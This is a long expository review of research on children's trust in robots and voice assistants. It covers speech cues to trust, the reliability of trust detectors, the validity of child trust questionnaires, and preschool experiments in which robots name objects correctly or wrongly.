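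The cues also varied between groups. Only native speakers of American English spoke faster after answers they disbelieved, and only native speakers of Mandarin, who were also speaking English, spoke at a higher average pitch. No feature was a reliable cue among women. The speed and pitch results also run opposite to those in Trust-UBA, where, in the clearest cases, participants spoke faster and at a higher pitch to the assistant they had reason to trust.

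Levitan and Hirschberg list several possible reasons for the conflict, including the language, the task and whether the conversation partner is a human or a machine. Another may be why the speaker distrusts the partner. An interviewer who suspects a lie has no need to speak slowly and clearly, because the other person understands. Someone using a poor voice assistant may speak that way because they worry it won't understand. A child who thinks the robot is wrong about Australia, but believes it hears well and means well, fits neither case.

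*Acoustic-Prosodic Cues to Trust and Mistrust in Spanish and English Dialogues* (Yu and Levitan, 2024) is a follow-up study of American English, Mandarin and Argentine Spanish speakers that included conversations with both people and machines. Several cues were stable across native languages, but some were not. A robot might therefore start from a common set of cues, but its makers would still have to check them for each language and for children.

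### What is known about children

In 2021, Beelen and colleagues listed cues to examine in children's speech: pitch, loudness, laughter, filled pauses such as "uhm", and dialogue acts (what an utterance does, such as asking or agreeing). By 2022, they were analysing the speech from the two-robot quiz, although it lacked clear examples of low trust. In *Measuring Trust in Children's Speech*, Velner (2023) presented the measurement as a step towards robots that support children's searches responsibly.

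The University of Twente staff page of Vanessa Evers, one of the researchers, gives the main title of the group's 2024 exploratory study as "Uhm... Are you sure?". The title contains a filled pause and a question, two of the cues planned in 2021. An exploratory study can find possible indicators of trust, but researchers have to confirm them with new recordings. If they test 20 independent cues that are unrelated to trust, with a 5% chance of a false positive for each, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one apparent indicator.

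Newer work suggests that personality, as well as trust, could affect how children speak to a robot. *Individual Variation in Phonetic Accommodation of Mandarin-Speaking Children during Conversations* (2024) examined how children adapt their pronunciation to a virtual robot. The children differed widely, and the differences were related to their personalities and only slightly influenced by how human-like the robot seemed to them. If this holds for other vocal cues, a detector could mistake an outgoing child for a trusting one.

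Comparing each child's voice with their own usual voice would remove stable differences of this kind, as the adjustment for speakers did in Trust-UBA. But a single museum visit may be too short for the robot to learn a child's usual voice. A robot at home has more time, but it would have to keep updating its baseline because a child's voice changes with age, and quickly around puberty.

### What the labels teach the detector

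Engineers build a trust detector by training a program on many recordings, each with a label such as "high trust" or "low trust". Researchers call these labels the ground truth, although they come from a questionnaire, a choice or the experimental condition and may be wrong.

Suppose the labels are right for 80 of 100 children. A detector that recognised every child's real trust would match only 80 labels, and would appear to be 80% accurate. One that reproduced the labels exactly would appear perfect but be wrong about 20 children. More generally, if a label is right with probability *q* and the detector is right about real trust with probability *a*, and their errors are unrelated, the detector matches the label with probability

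*aq* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *q*)

With *q* at 80% and *a* at 90%, this comes to 74%. A good detector can therefore get a modest score because the labels are poor, or a detector can score highly because it has learned the labels' mistakes. To check whether poor labels are distorting the score, researchers need a second measure of trust with different faults, such as whether the child adopts the robot's answers.

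Experimental conditions usually change more than trust. In the Twente pilot session, the robot meant to seem untrustworthy had a monotonous voice. Children who adapt to a robot's speech might answer in a flatter voice too. A program trained on those recordings could learn to recognise this imitation, and would then report low trust whenever a robot spoke flatly, even if the child believed it.

Gauder and colleagues also used the condition as the label, and acknowledge that their program detects the assistant's reliability as a stand-in for trust. This matters for overtrust because someone who talks to the unreliable assistant as trustingly as to the reliable one may well be overtrusting, but if the program classifies that person as talking to the reliable one, the scoring counts it as an error. These are the people the robot has to find in the sense-think-act loop. A better test would score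 the program against each person's confidence in each answer, which Trust-UBA also contains. The researchers left this for later because people use rating scales so differently.

The label also determines which kind of trust a detector finds, and when. In an experiment with 40 participants, Ning, Centeio Jorge and colleagues (2026) had a robot invite people to talk about a personal concern with the help of picture cards. Cognitive trust, which rests on judgements such as whether the robot is competent, formed early, while affective trust, which rests on feeling, grew gradually. A detector trained only on first meetings might later classify a child's growing fondness for the robot as growing belief in what it says.

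### When the robot mishears the child

Speech recognition works less well for children than for adults, and this affects all three groups of cues. If the child says "Canberra" and the recogniser writes "can bear a", the robot misses a shared word. Measuring speaking speed also depends on the transcript. Gauder and colleagues counted syllables from hand-corrected transcripts, but hand correction isn't possible during a live conversation.

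People also speak differently to a system that has just misheard them. To keep this effect out of their results, Gauder and colleagues discarded everything a person said in a series after the first error that made the assistant ask for a repetition. Under this rule, 39 of the 84 adults were left out of the analysis of trust ratings because they met such an error too early.

A robot for children would run out of speech unaffected by its errors sooner. If it fails on 5% of questions, independently of one another, it has a 54% chance of handling 12 without an error. If it fails on 15%, the chance is 14%. A child who has been misheard may also trust the robot less, with good reason, so the robot can't simply subtract the effect of its errors on the child's voice.

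### Acting on every alarm

Even a detector that overcame these problems would make mistakes, and a robot that relied on it would sometimes cast doubt on its answers needlessly. Suppose a child overtrusts a robot in 40 of 100 exchanges, and the detector is right 70% of the time, whether or not the child is overtrusting. It would catch 28 of the 40 cases of overtrust, miss 12, and raise 18 false alarms in the other 60 exchanges. Of its 46 alarms, 28 would be correct, or about 61%.

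The next table compares this detector with two less favourable cases. In the first, accuracy falls to 55%, which is the best Trust-UBA result for a single question. In the second, overtrust is rarer.

| Detector's accuracy | Cases of overtrust in 100 | Alarms | Correct alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 46 | 28 | 12 |
| 55% | 40 | 49 | 22 | 18 |
| 70% | 10 | 34 | 7 | 3 |

At 55% accuracy, 45% of the alarms are correct, hardly better than the 40% expected from picking exchanges at random. When overtrust is rare, even the better detector is wrong in 27 of its 34 alarms. A robot that reduced overtrust would therefore make its own alarms less reliable.

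Whether the robot should act on every alarm depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an intervention always works when the child overtrusts, acting on every alarm from the detector in the first row does less harm than never intervening or always intervening, as long as a missed case of overtrust is between 0.64 and 3.5 times as bad as a needless intervention. Below that range, the robot would do better to give no warnings, and above it, to warn about every answer. At 55% accuracy, the range shrinks to between about 1.2 and 1.8, so the detector would rarely be worth having.

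The robot could wait for two alarms in a row before casting doubt on its answer. If the child's level of trust stayed the same through both exchanges and the detector's errors were independent, 78% of these double alarms would be correct, but the robot would miss about half the cases of overtrust. However, errors that come from a child's way of talking are not independent. If the detector treats quick replies as a sign of trust, a child who always answers quickly may set off repeated false alarms, and the robot would keep casting doubt on its own answers even though the child's trust was appropriate.

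## Questionnaires that ask children how much they trust a machine

The labels used to train a program to recognise trust in a child's voice often come from questionnaires, so any fault in the questions affects the program. Researchers wrote most trust questionnaires for adults, in settings such as aviation and online shopping, but two groups have since written scales for children. The K-AI Trust scale, which Ragone and colleagues published in 2026, measures trust in AI systems in general. An older Dutch scale measures trust in one robot that the child has just met.

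### Rewriting an adult questionnaire

Ragone and colleagues began with an adult scale of dispositional trust, six statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Teachers at a primary school in Altamura, Italy, helped adapt it. Children found the word "machines" hard to interpret, so the researchers wrote about computers and voice assistants such as Alexa instead. Then 289 children aged 9 to 11 filled in the adapted scale on tablets or laptops.

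The adapted scale still worked poorly. To show trust, children had to disagree with a statement that they mostly distrust computers. Answers to it barely correlated with answers to the other five statements (0.09), and the researchers dropped it. Ragone and colleagues considered another statement, "My tendency to trust computers is high", too abstract for this age because children have to look back over their behaviour and sum it up as a tendency.

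The new scale replaces such statements with concrete questions. The statement about distrust became a question about whether systems like Alexa and platforms like TikTok are safe to use. A statement about relying on a computer became a question about whether systems like ChatGPT are useful. The new questions are easier but don't measure quite the same thing, since a child can think TikTok is safe and still doubt what people say on it.

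The researchers added questions based on children's rights, such as whether AI treats everyone equally and whether it should ask permission before using personal data. Eighty-five of the original children tried this preliminary version. Each child first spent a few minutes asking ChatGPT at least two maths questions aloud, ranging from 2 + 7 to 2345 × 569.

The final version has nine questions. Ragone and colleagues removed those on harm and equal treatment, which they judged less suitable for the age group. They also dropped those on letting AI make decisions, such as which school to attend. They brought back two ideas from the adult scale: relying on a computer for help, and trusting one without knowing how to use it. This version was answered by 85 children, mostly the same ones as before, after a different task with an AI system.

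### How nine questions became one score

Suppose the pupils in a class rate how much they like football, running and swimming. If those who like one sport tend to like the others, a single hidden quantity, a liking for sport, could explain the pattern. Factor analysis looks for such hidden quantities, called factors, in the correlations between answers. Each question has a loading, a number that shows how closely its answers follow the factor, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly.

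If a single factor explains everything two questions have in common, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. Questions with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.42. In an exploratory analysis, researchers look for the number of factors that best fits the data. In a confirmatory analysis, they fix the number in advance and check how far the predicted correlations are from the observed ones.

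The exploratory analysis of the K-AI answers pointed to one factor, which accounted for 32% of the variation. The question about permission had a loading of only 0.07 on this factor, which may be because children who trust a system and those who don't both want it to ask before it uses their data. Ragone and colleagues left this question out of the confirmatory analysis, along with one about the protection of personal information, but kept both in the printed questionnaire.

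They also calculated Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of questions hangs together. For *k* questions with an average correlation of *r*, its standardised form is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

The nine questions had an average correlation of 0.23, which gives an alpha of 0.73, just above the 0.70 that researchers often treat as the minimum. But alpha rises with the number of questions, so 18 questions with the same average correlation would reach 0.84. A high alpha also doesn't show that the questions measure trust.

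The table compares the confirmatory results for the adapted adult scale, the K-AI scale and the trust scale from the Dutch study. CFI measures how much better the model predicts the correlations between questions than one that treats the questions as unrelated. SRMR is roughly the typical gap between the predicted and real correlations. By common rules of thumb, CFI should be above 0.95 and SRMR below 0.08.

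| Scale | Children | Questions | Alpha | CFI | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted adult scale | 289 | 5 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| K-AI Trust | 85 | 7 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Dutch trust scale | 87 | 4 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The K-AI scale misses both targets for model fit, while the adult scale it was meant to improve on meets them easily. Good fit alone is weak evidence for the adult scale, though, because its questions are only weakly related, which leaves little correlation for a one-factor model to explain.

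Ragone and colleagues kept the one-factor model because it was simpler and made theoretical sense. A model with two factors, usefulness and transparency, fitted no better (CFI of 0.80) and did worse on AIC and BIC, two scores that weigh fit against complexity. However, the reported degrees of freedom (14 and 26) show that the one-factor model covered seven questions and the two-factor model nine. AIC and BIC normally rise when a model covers more questions, so this comparison can't establish how many factors there are.

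The wording may have produced part of the single factor. The two questions with the highest loadings, 0.68 and 0.73, are nearly identical. One asks whether the child would trust intelligent systems more if they knew exactly how the systems worked, and the other asks the same about knowing how the systems used their data. The meaning of a high answer is also unclear, because a child who already trusts AI completely has no room for more trust and might answer "never", while a doubtful child might answer "always".

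### What 85 children can establish

A sample of 85 is large enough to identify a question that clearly doesn't belong, such as the one about permission. It also gives a rough estimate of reliability, with a 95% range of 0.62 to 0.80 for the nine-question alpha. But if the measured correlation between two questions is 0.23, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.42, and a factor analysis of nine questions depends on 36 such correlations.

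The sample is large enough to provide evidence against the one-factor model. The model's RMSEA, a measure of misfit, was 0.13, and values above 0.10 are usually considered poor. With 85 children, the 90% range is about 0.07 to 0.18, so the true fit could be mediocre or very bad but is unlikely to be good. The researchers also ran the exploratory and confirmatory analyses on the same children. A confirmatory analysis is more convincing with new children, because a model chosen to suit one group tends to fit that group better than it fits others.

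Ragone and colleagues found no significant difference in how the scale worked for boys and girls or for younger and older children. With 39 boys and 46 girls, they could easily have missed a real difference. All the children went to one school, so the results can't show how the scale would work in another country.

The correlation between the K-AI scale and the adapted adult scale, −0.14 (range −0.34 to 0.08), is harder to explain. Ragone and colleagues take this as evidence that their scale measures something different, the situational trust that a child forms while using AI. Yet three of its nine questions come from the adult scale, and one would normally expect children who tend to trust technology to trust AI a little more. The correlation would also be near zero if one of the scales measured mostly noise. One of the nine questions names ChatGPT, but none is about the conversation the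 child has just had, so it is doubtful that they measure much situational trust.

### A scale about secrets and honesty

The Dutch scale came out of research on friendship. *Closeness, trust, and perceived social support in child-robot relationship formation* (van Straten, Kühne and colleagues, 2020) presents three short scales for children who have met a robot. It defines trust as the belief that someone is benevolent and honest, and takes its four trust statements from a 1980 scale for adults in close relationships. Children rate how far they feel that they can trust the robot, that it can keep one of their secrets, that it is honest, and that it is trustworthy. Five other statements measure closeness, such as "Nao is a friend", and four measure perceived social support, such as whether the robot would cheer the child up in times of trouble.

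The researchers tested the scales on 87 children aged 7 to 11, the same children who gave their reasons for trust in *Technological and interpersonal trust in child-robot interaction*. Each child spent about eight minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot that an experimenter secretly controlled. In a guessing game, the robot made claims about itself, such as that it loved to eat fries, and the child guessed whether they were true. An interviewer in another room then read the scales' statements aloud.

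A single factor fitted the four trust statements well, and a joint model with separate factors for closeness, trust and support also fitted. But the trust and closeness factors correlated at 0.73, so they shared about half their variation. Van Straten and colleagues call the joint result preliminary because the model estimates many quantities from few children.

They then checked whether trust was related to other traits and feelings as expected. Trust was higher among agreeable children (a correlation of 0.47) and those more attached to the robot (0.43), and lower among those who feared it (−0.28), but it had no clear relation to social anxiety. These are sensible checks for a measure of friendship, but they don't show whether a child with a high score would believe what the robot says about facts, such as the capital of Australia.

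The Dutch scale measures interpersonal trust, as van Straten and colleagues acknowledge. The K-AI scale comes closer to measuring technological trust, with questions about usefulness and safety, although it also covers privacy. A child who would tell Nao a secret but thinks computers are unsafe could score high on the Dutch scale and low on the K-AI scale. Both scores could be accurate, so researchers can't substitute one scale for the other.

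Neither scale has a question directly about trust in information. The closest question comes from a separate questionnaire on children's experience of AI, in which Ragone and colleagues asked whether what a voice assistant says is always true. About 17% of the children said yes, 51% said sometimes, 18% said no, and 14% had never thought about it. Voice assistants make mistakes, so the children who said yes trusted them too much. The other answers are harder to judge. "Sometimes", for example, could mean that one in ten of the assistant's answers is true, or nine in ten.

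### How children's answers can mislead

Van Straten and colleagues tried to keep children from answering to please adults. They marked the answer options with bars of increasing height rather than smiling and frowning faces, because faces suggest that one answer is better. They also let children practise with statements about candy and Brussels sprouts. Even so, the average trust score was 4.60 out of 5.

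The children may simply have been excited about meeting a new robot, and van Straten and colleagues suspect that scores would become more varied over several meetings. *Five Degrees of Happiness*, a paper on smiley-face scales for children, suggests that very positive ratings may come from poorly chosen answer options as well as from the wish to please. A child whose opinion matches none of the options still has to pick one.

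Crowding at the top of the scale is a particular problem for research on overtrust. A child who thinks the robot is usually honest and a child who thinks it could never be wrong may both give it 5 out of 5. The questionnaire then fails to single out the children who trust the robot too much, who are the most important to identify. Crowding also leaves little room to measure a rise in trust, because the average score is only 0.4 points below the maximum.

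Van Straten and colleagues avoided phrases such as "a bit" because a child who considers the robot a true friend can't sensibly rate the statement that it feels a bit like a friend. They also avoided negative statements because younger children find them hard to rate. On the K-AI scale, "I don't know" is the middle answer and counts as 3 points out of 5, so a child who doesn't understand the questions can end up with a score that looks like moderate trust.

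In both studies, the children answered the questions after the conversation had ended. If a child believed the robot at first and began to doubt it halfway through, a single score combines the belief and the doubt. A program that uses this score to label the whole recording will learn from some mislabeled speech. The Dutch children also had to answer 86 questions on various subjects in about 15 minutes, which may have tired some of them.

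### What the wider research found

Behavioural measures avoid some of these faults. In *A Meta-analysis on Children's Trust in Social Robots*, Stower, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2021) combined the results of 20 studies with children aged 3 to 17 to see whether the choice of measure matters and what else affects children's trust. They separated social trust, the belief that a robot will keep its word, from competency trust, the belief that it is competent or reliable. Studies measured social trust by asking children whether they would tell the robot a secret, or by recording how much they told it. They measured competency trust through ratings of how helpful the robot was, or through tasks in which children chose whose answer to accept.

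The 20 studies yielded 52 effect sizes: 20 for social trust, 19 for competency trust and 13 for liking or friendship. Each effect size is the difference between two conditions, measured in standard deviations. Stower and colleagues mainly compared more human-like conditions, such as a robot with more social behaviour or a human interviewer, with more machine-like ones. A positive number means children trusted the human-like condition more.

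| Outcome | Effect size | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Social trust, analysed alone | 0.18 | −0.02 to 0.38 |
| Competency trust, analysed alone | 0.17 | −0.07 to 0.41 |
| Social trust, in a joint analysis | 0.18 | −0.05 to 0.40 |
| Competency trust, in a joint analysis | −0.26 | −0.45 to −0.07 |

The effect of human-like features on competency trust changes from positive to negative when the researchers analyse both kinds of trust together. They take this as tentative evidence that such features lower competency trust, but a finding that depends so heavily on the statistical model is a poor basis for designing a robot. Their result for robots that make mistakes is just as fragile. Analysed alone, from only three effect sizes, competency trust was 1.80 standard deviations higher when the robot erred. In the joint analysis the difference was 0.20, with a range that includes zero.

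The type of measure may matter, but the evidence is weak. In the joint analysis, human-like features lowered competency trust by 0.27 when children knew what the researchers were measuring, as in a questionnaire. When children didn't know, the effect was 0.02, but this estimate is very uncertain (range −0.51 to 0.54). If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. For social trust analysed alone, the effects were 0.27 with measures of behaviour and 0.12 with self-report, and neither was significant.

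Most of the studies were too small to detect effects of this size. Stower and colleagues calculate that a typical study comparing two groups had about an 11% chance of detecting the average effect on social trust and would need 491 children in each group to have an 80% chance. They call for shared definitions and measures, and describe the Dutch scales as a first step. The K-AI scale came five years later, but it doesn't clearly belong to either of their categories because it combines usefulness, safety and privacy in one score.

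### What a trust score leaves out

The average score on the final K-AI scale was 3.03 out of 5. Ragone and colleagues conclude that the children neither overtrusted nor distrusted AI and that most were cautious and balanced. But the middle of the scale isn't necessarily the right amount of trust, because a score of 3 may be too low for an excellent tutor and far too high for a toy that makes up its answers.

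During the preliminary test, ChatGPT gave some children wrong answers, depending on the noise in the hall and how they phrased their questions. The researchers noticed surprise, amusement and confusion, but they didn't report how many answers were wrong or who heard them. Two children with the same score may therefore have had different reasons to trust the system. One may have asked for 2 + 7 and checked the answer easily, while the other asked for 2345 × 569 and had to accept the answer without checking it.

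A trust score can also change while the robot's accuracy stays the same. In *Transparency about a robot's lack of human psychological capacities*, van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020) lowered the trust of children aged 8 and 9 by telling them that the robot lacked these capacities, although the robot said the same things to every child. The score alone can't show whether these children's trust became better calibrated or they merely became more suspicious.

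To detect overtrust, researchers would have to measure the robot's accuracy in the same setting. Ragone and colleagues made audio recordings, so someone could mark each answer as right or wrong. But two questions per child are too few to estimate the robot's reliability. If a robot gets 80% of questions right, a 20-question test has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, compared with about 6 points for a 200-question test. Children should ask the test questions in a similarly noisy place, because some of the robot's errors come from mishearing.

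Researchers would also need to express trust in the same unit as accuracy, for example by asking the child how many answers out of ten are right. If the child gives an estimate after each answer, researchers can calculate two things:

- overtrust = average confidence − share of answers that are right
- resolution = average confidence in right answers − average confidence in wrong answers

Suppose a robot gets 12 of 20 answers right, or 60%. Maya is 60% confident in every answer, so her overtrust is zero. Her resolution is also zero, because she is no more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones. Leo is 85% confident in the right answers and 35% confident in the wrong ones. His average confidence is 65%, so he overtrusts the robot by 5 points, but his resolution is 50 points and he knows much better than Maya which answers to doubt. The two might still get the same score on an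 ordinary trust questionnaire.

Asking for an estimate after every answer hints that the robot might be wrong, which could itself lower a child's trust. To test this, researchers could ask some children after every answer and others only at the end, then compare how many wrong answers each group adopts. If the children asked after every answer adopt fewer, the questions have probably lowered the trust they were meant to measure.

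## Preschool children and a robot that names objects wrongly

Three-year-olds can choose whom to ask for help, although they can't rate a robot's honesty on a five-point scale. Developmental psychologists use such choices to study selective trust, which means believing some informants more than others. An informant is anyone or anything that offers a child information. Early experiments used people and puppets as informants, and over the past ten years researchers have also used robots.

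### How the experiment works

The experiment begins with an informant looking at an object the child knows (a ball, a car or a hairbrush) and naming it correctly or incorrectly. Psychologists call this the history phase because it gives the informant a track record. In the test phase, the informant uses an invented word to name an object the child has probably never seen, such as a lobster cracker.

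In the common version, the child watches two informants, one always right and the other always wrong. The experimenter then shows the strange object and asks which informant the child wants to ask about it. Both informants name the object, one calling it a "gobi" and the other a "danu", for example, and the child decides which name is right. Researchers measure trust by how often the child asks or believes the informant who was always right. A child who guesses will choose that informant half the time. Other researchers show each child only one informant and record whether the child accepts the new word.

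The word has to be invented. No child can know what a gobi is, and neither name sounds more likely than the other, so the child can only choose based on the informants.

This choice measures trust in information, which neither the K-AI scale nor the Dutch scale does directly. The experimenter asks about the object, not the robot, so the child has less reason to flatter anyone and doesn't need to understand the word "trustworthy". In the Twente pilot session, a naming task would have recorded that a child was ready to follow the robot's answers despite reporting distrust of it.

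When children choose between two robots' names for an object, their choice shows only which robot they prefer. A child who picks "gobi" over the other robot's name may still be unsure of both robots. If children choose the accurate robot 70% of the time, that doesn't mean they are 70% confident in it, so comparing that percentage with the robot's accuracy can't show overtrust.

### Two robots on a daycare table

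For *What? That's Not a Chair!*, Geiskkovitch, Thiessen and colleagues (2019) took two Nao robots to a daycare in Winnipeg, Canada. They recruited 21 children aged 3 to 5 and analysed the choices of 17, excluding two who were too shy, one who was afraid of the robot, and one who kept handing over both objects. The robots looked and sounded the same, and a research assistant in the room controlled them. One robot named a ball, a car, a dog and a plate correctly, and the other got all four wrong. The children also named these objects, to check that they knew the right words.

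Next, both robots used the same invented word for different objects. One might call a garlic press a "ferber" while the other called a door stop a "ferber." The experimenter then asked the child for the ferber. Over four rounds, the children handed over the object the accurate robot had named 71% of the time (uncertainty range about 54% to 87%).

In a later, harder test, each robot called its own object a "gilly", but the experimenter asked for a "cheena", a word neither robot had used. A child who believes the accurate robot about the gilly should work out that the other object is the cheena. Birch, Vauthier and Bloom found in 2008 that 3- and 4-year-olds could do this with puppets. The Winnipeg children made the expected choice only about 57% of the time, which is statistically no different from guessing.

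Geiskkovitch and colleagues offer several explanations for this result. The robots may have distracted the children. The children may also have mixed up the two robots, which were identical, whereas the puppets in earlier studies looked different from each other. The researchers had also added a task between the two tests, which gave the children time to forget which robot had been wrong. The result could also be due to chance. With 17 children, the true share making the expected choice could be anywhere from about 37% to 78%, so the result is weak evidence that children reason differently about robots and puppets. The researchers afterwards compared the sexes and found that boys made the expected choice 80% of the time and girls 25%, but this comparison involved ten boys and seven girls and needs a larger sample.

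The new task tested whether the children would obey the robots. At clean-up time, one robot told the child to put the basket of toys on a red sheet of paper, and the other told the child to put it on a white one. Eight of the 17 children followed the accurate robot the first time, and only four did the second time. The researchers report neither result as significant, though chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 only about 5% of the time. There was no sign that wrong names made the children less willing to follow a robot's instructions. The adults studied by Salem and colleagues also complied with a robot that they rated as unreliable.

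### Whether the robot seems to have a mind

A robot's accuracy may matter little to a child who doesn't think the robot can know things. Brink and Wellman (2018) presented early results on this question in *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots* and published the full research in 2020. Young (2020) describes the two experiments in *What makes a good robot teacher?*

In the first, 60 three-year-olds watched videos of a purple and an orange Nao with a woman sitting between them. One robot named familiar objects correctly and the other got them all wrong. The children preferred to learn new words from the accurate robot. Afterwards, the researchers asked the children whether the robots could think for themselves and choose to move, and whether they could feel pain or fear. Children who more strongly believed the robots could think and decide were more likely to favour the accurate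 one.

In the second experiment, 47 other three-year-olds watched two faceless machines that looked a bit like plastic sea urchins. Each machine spoke in the same robotic voice as before when a hand pulled its string. The children recognised which machine had been accurate, but didn't consistently trust it.

Besides lacking an apparent mind, the machines had no faces and didn't interact with the woman, and any of these differences could have mattered. The link in the first experiment is a correlation, and the children gave their opinions of the robots after choosing between them, so their trust may have shaped their opinions.

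Later studies suggest that an apparent mind matters less to older preschoolers. In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) tested 168 children aged 4 to 7 and found no link between children's trust in a robot and their belief that it could think or tell good from bad. Children did trust it more if they believed it knew the answers to many questions. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots*, Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann (2026) report that five-year-olds endorsed accurate robots that showed very little sign of a mind. The kind of mind may still matter to older children, since Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025) found in *The Minds That Matter* that 6- to 9-year-olds preferred to get facts from a robot that could reason and remember rather than from one that had feelings.

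### A person who makes the same mistakes

Young children tend to believe what people tell them, even people who have been wrong before. Li and Yow (2024) tested whether this leniency extends to robots in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more than an inaccurate robot informant*. They studied 120 children aged 3 to 5 in Singapore in 2017 and 2018. Each child saw either a Nao robot or a woman name familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. According to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*, the woman matched her movements to the robot's. An experimenter sat next to the child and asked the questions, so that the child wouldn't feel pressure to agree with the informant.

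Children accepted new words from an accurate robot about as readily as from an accurate woman. They accepted them less readily from an inaccurate robot than from an inaccurate woman, as Li and Yow had already reported in a conference abstract, *Do children really have a trust bias?* The later paper found this difference in the younger half of the sample, children below about four years and seven months. Older children distrusted the inaccurate robot and the inaccurate woman about equally. Li and Yow suggest that younger children pay more attention to who is speaking, while older children pay more attention to how reliable the speaker has been.

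The age difference is based on small groups of children. Each of the four combinations of informant and accuracy was split by age, leaving about 15 children per group. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about one standard deviation, which is large.

Other experiments give children a robot and a person who contradict each other. In *People Do Not Always Know Best* (2023), Baumann, Goldman and colleagues had a Nao name familiar objects correctly while a person named them wrongly. Canadian three-year-olds then accepted new words from both equally often, but five-year-olds learned more from the robot. Huang's *Preschoolers and competent robot* (2023) reports similar results with a robot that looked like a truck, so the robot's shape made little difference. These findings fit Li and Yow's account. For the three-year-olds,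 the fact that the person was human seems to have offset the naming errors. Goldman and colleagues found the same pattern at age three in their 2026 experiments, in which the informants used gestures instead of words.

The 2024 study *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?* provides some contrary evidence. Stower, Kappas and Sommer showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 online videos of a robot and a human naming objects. For some children both were accurate, for others only the robot was, and for the rest only the human was. When only one informant had been accurate, children preferred that one. When both had been accurate and then gave conflicting names for a new object, children tended to favour the robot. Dolan (2024) adds in *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* that this preference for the robot was stronger among younger children, while older ones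 increasingly favoured the human.

The children also picked the unreliable human as the one who did things on purpose, but did not judge the unreliable robot that way. Dolan reports that they preferred the robot as a friend, as a teacher and to share a secret with, especially where it had been accurate. A naming error can therefore lower children's trust in a robot's information without much changing their interpersonal trust in it.

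### Beyond the names of things

Nearly all these experiments use object names, but children ask robots about much more. An experiment in April and May 2025 also covered physical science, life science and mathematics, with 107 children aged about four and a half to six and a half at a kindergarten in southeastern China. Each child saw a picture of a Nao robot with a synthetic voice and a video of a woman who contradicted it. At first, the robot was always right for 51 children, and the woman was always right for the other 56.

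Each subject had a different robot and woman, with their own record of right and wrong claims. In physical science, for example, one informant claimed that ice melts when it gets cold. The robot and the woman then disagreed about something the child couldn't know, such as whether an unfamiliar red object would float. The table shows how often children believed the informant who had been right.

| Subject | Robot had been right | Woman had been right |
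|---|---|---|
| Object names | 87% | 77% |
| Physical science | 75% | 64% |
| Life science | 71% | 67% |
| Mathematics | 73% | 72% |

Children favoured the accurate informant in every subject, but more strongly in some than in others. They believed an accurate robot more often about object names than about any of the sciences, so the pattern doesn't suggest that they regarded robots as science experts.

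Children's preference for whom to ask was least clear in physical science. When the woman had been right, children still chose to ask the robot 51% of the time, compared with 36% for object names. Physics may be hard for this age group, or some children may not have been sure that the wrong statements were wrong. Preschoolers know that a cup isn't a shoe, but a child who is unsure about melting ice can't use an error about it to judge who is reliable. The experiment didn't record how many children noticed the errors, so it can't separate these explanations.

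The study also measured how well children reasoned about what people and robots want, believe and know. When the robot had been right, children who were better at this were slightly less likely to believe it, with correlations of −0.16 for reasoning about people and −0.13 for reasoning about robots. This fits poorly with the idea that seeing a mind in a robot increases trust in it. But with 51 children, the true correlation for reasoning about robots could be anywhere from about −0.39 to 0.15, and being good at reasoning about a robot's beliefs isn't the same as thinking that it really has them.

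Because each subject had new informants, nobody learned whether errors in one subject lower trust in another.

### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments that compare robots with people asked children to make different decisions.

| Experiment | Ages | The child's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Yow | 3 to 5 | Accept or reject one informant's word | Younger children were harder on an inaccurate robot than on an inaccurate person |
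| Baumann, Goldman and colleagues | 3 and 5 | Believe an accurate robot or an inaccurate person | No preference at 3, robot at 5 |
| Stower, Kappas and Sommer | 3 to 6 | Believe a robot or a person, with one or both accurate | The accurate one, or the robot if both were |
| Chinese kindergarten | 4 to 6 | Believe a robot or a person, with one accurate | The accurate one |
| Flanagan and colleagues | 4 to 7 | Follow one partner's suggestion or pick another word | No overall difference between robot and person |

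Differences in what children had to decide explain some of the conflict between these findings. Children in Li and Yow's study trusted an accurate robot and an accurate person equally, while those in the 2024 video study preferred the robot. A child who would accept a new word from either informant alone has to reject one when the two disagree, and then even a slight liking for robots is enough to make the child choose the robot. Experiments with one informant are closer to the situation of a child alone with a talking toy, and experiments with two are closer to that of a child who hears one thing from the toy and another from a parent.

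The age results are harder to reconcile. In Singapore and Canada, the youngest children were more willing to trust an inaccurate person than an inaccurate robot, but in the video study the youngest children were the most inclined to favour the robot. Novelty may explain part of this, since a robot on a screen is exciting and the children met it only once. Familiarity with technology may explain more. Li and Yow's data are from 2017 and 2018, and Asia Research News notes that children who have had little contact with robots may trust them less than people. Children who have since grown up with talking machines at home could start with a different level of trust, but none of these experiments followed the same children over time.

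Video shows every child exactly the same robot and gives a shy child less to fear. In Winnipeg, three of 21 children dropped out because they were shy or afraid of a robot on the table. If such children are also more wary of what a robot tells them, an in-person experiment loses some of its most distrustful participants. But video can't show how a child treats a robot in the same room, and most of the table's direct comparisons between robots and people were on screens. One exception is *Shall I Trust You?* (Di Dio, Manzi and colleagues, 2020), in which preschool and school-age children played a game in person with a human or a robot. The study generally found no substantial difference in how the children trusted the two.

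### Mistakes a child cannot see

The experiments depend on mistakes that four-year-olds can easily recognise, such as calling a car a book. In *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026) point out that a child can judge informants by their past accuracy only if the child has seen their earlier answers and knows independently whether those answers were right. A child who asks a robot a question usually lacks that knowledge, as did the child who wrote down "Sydney".

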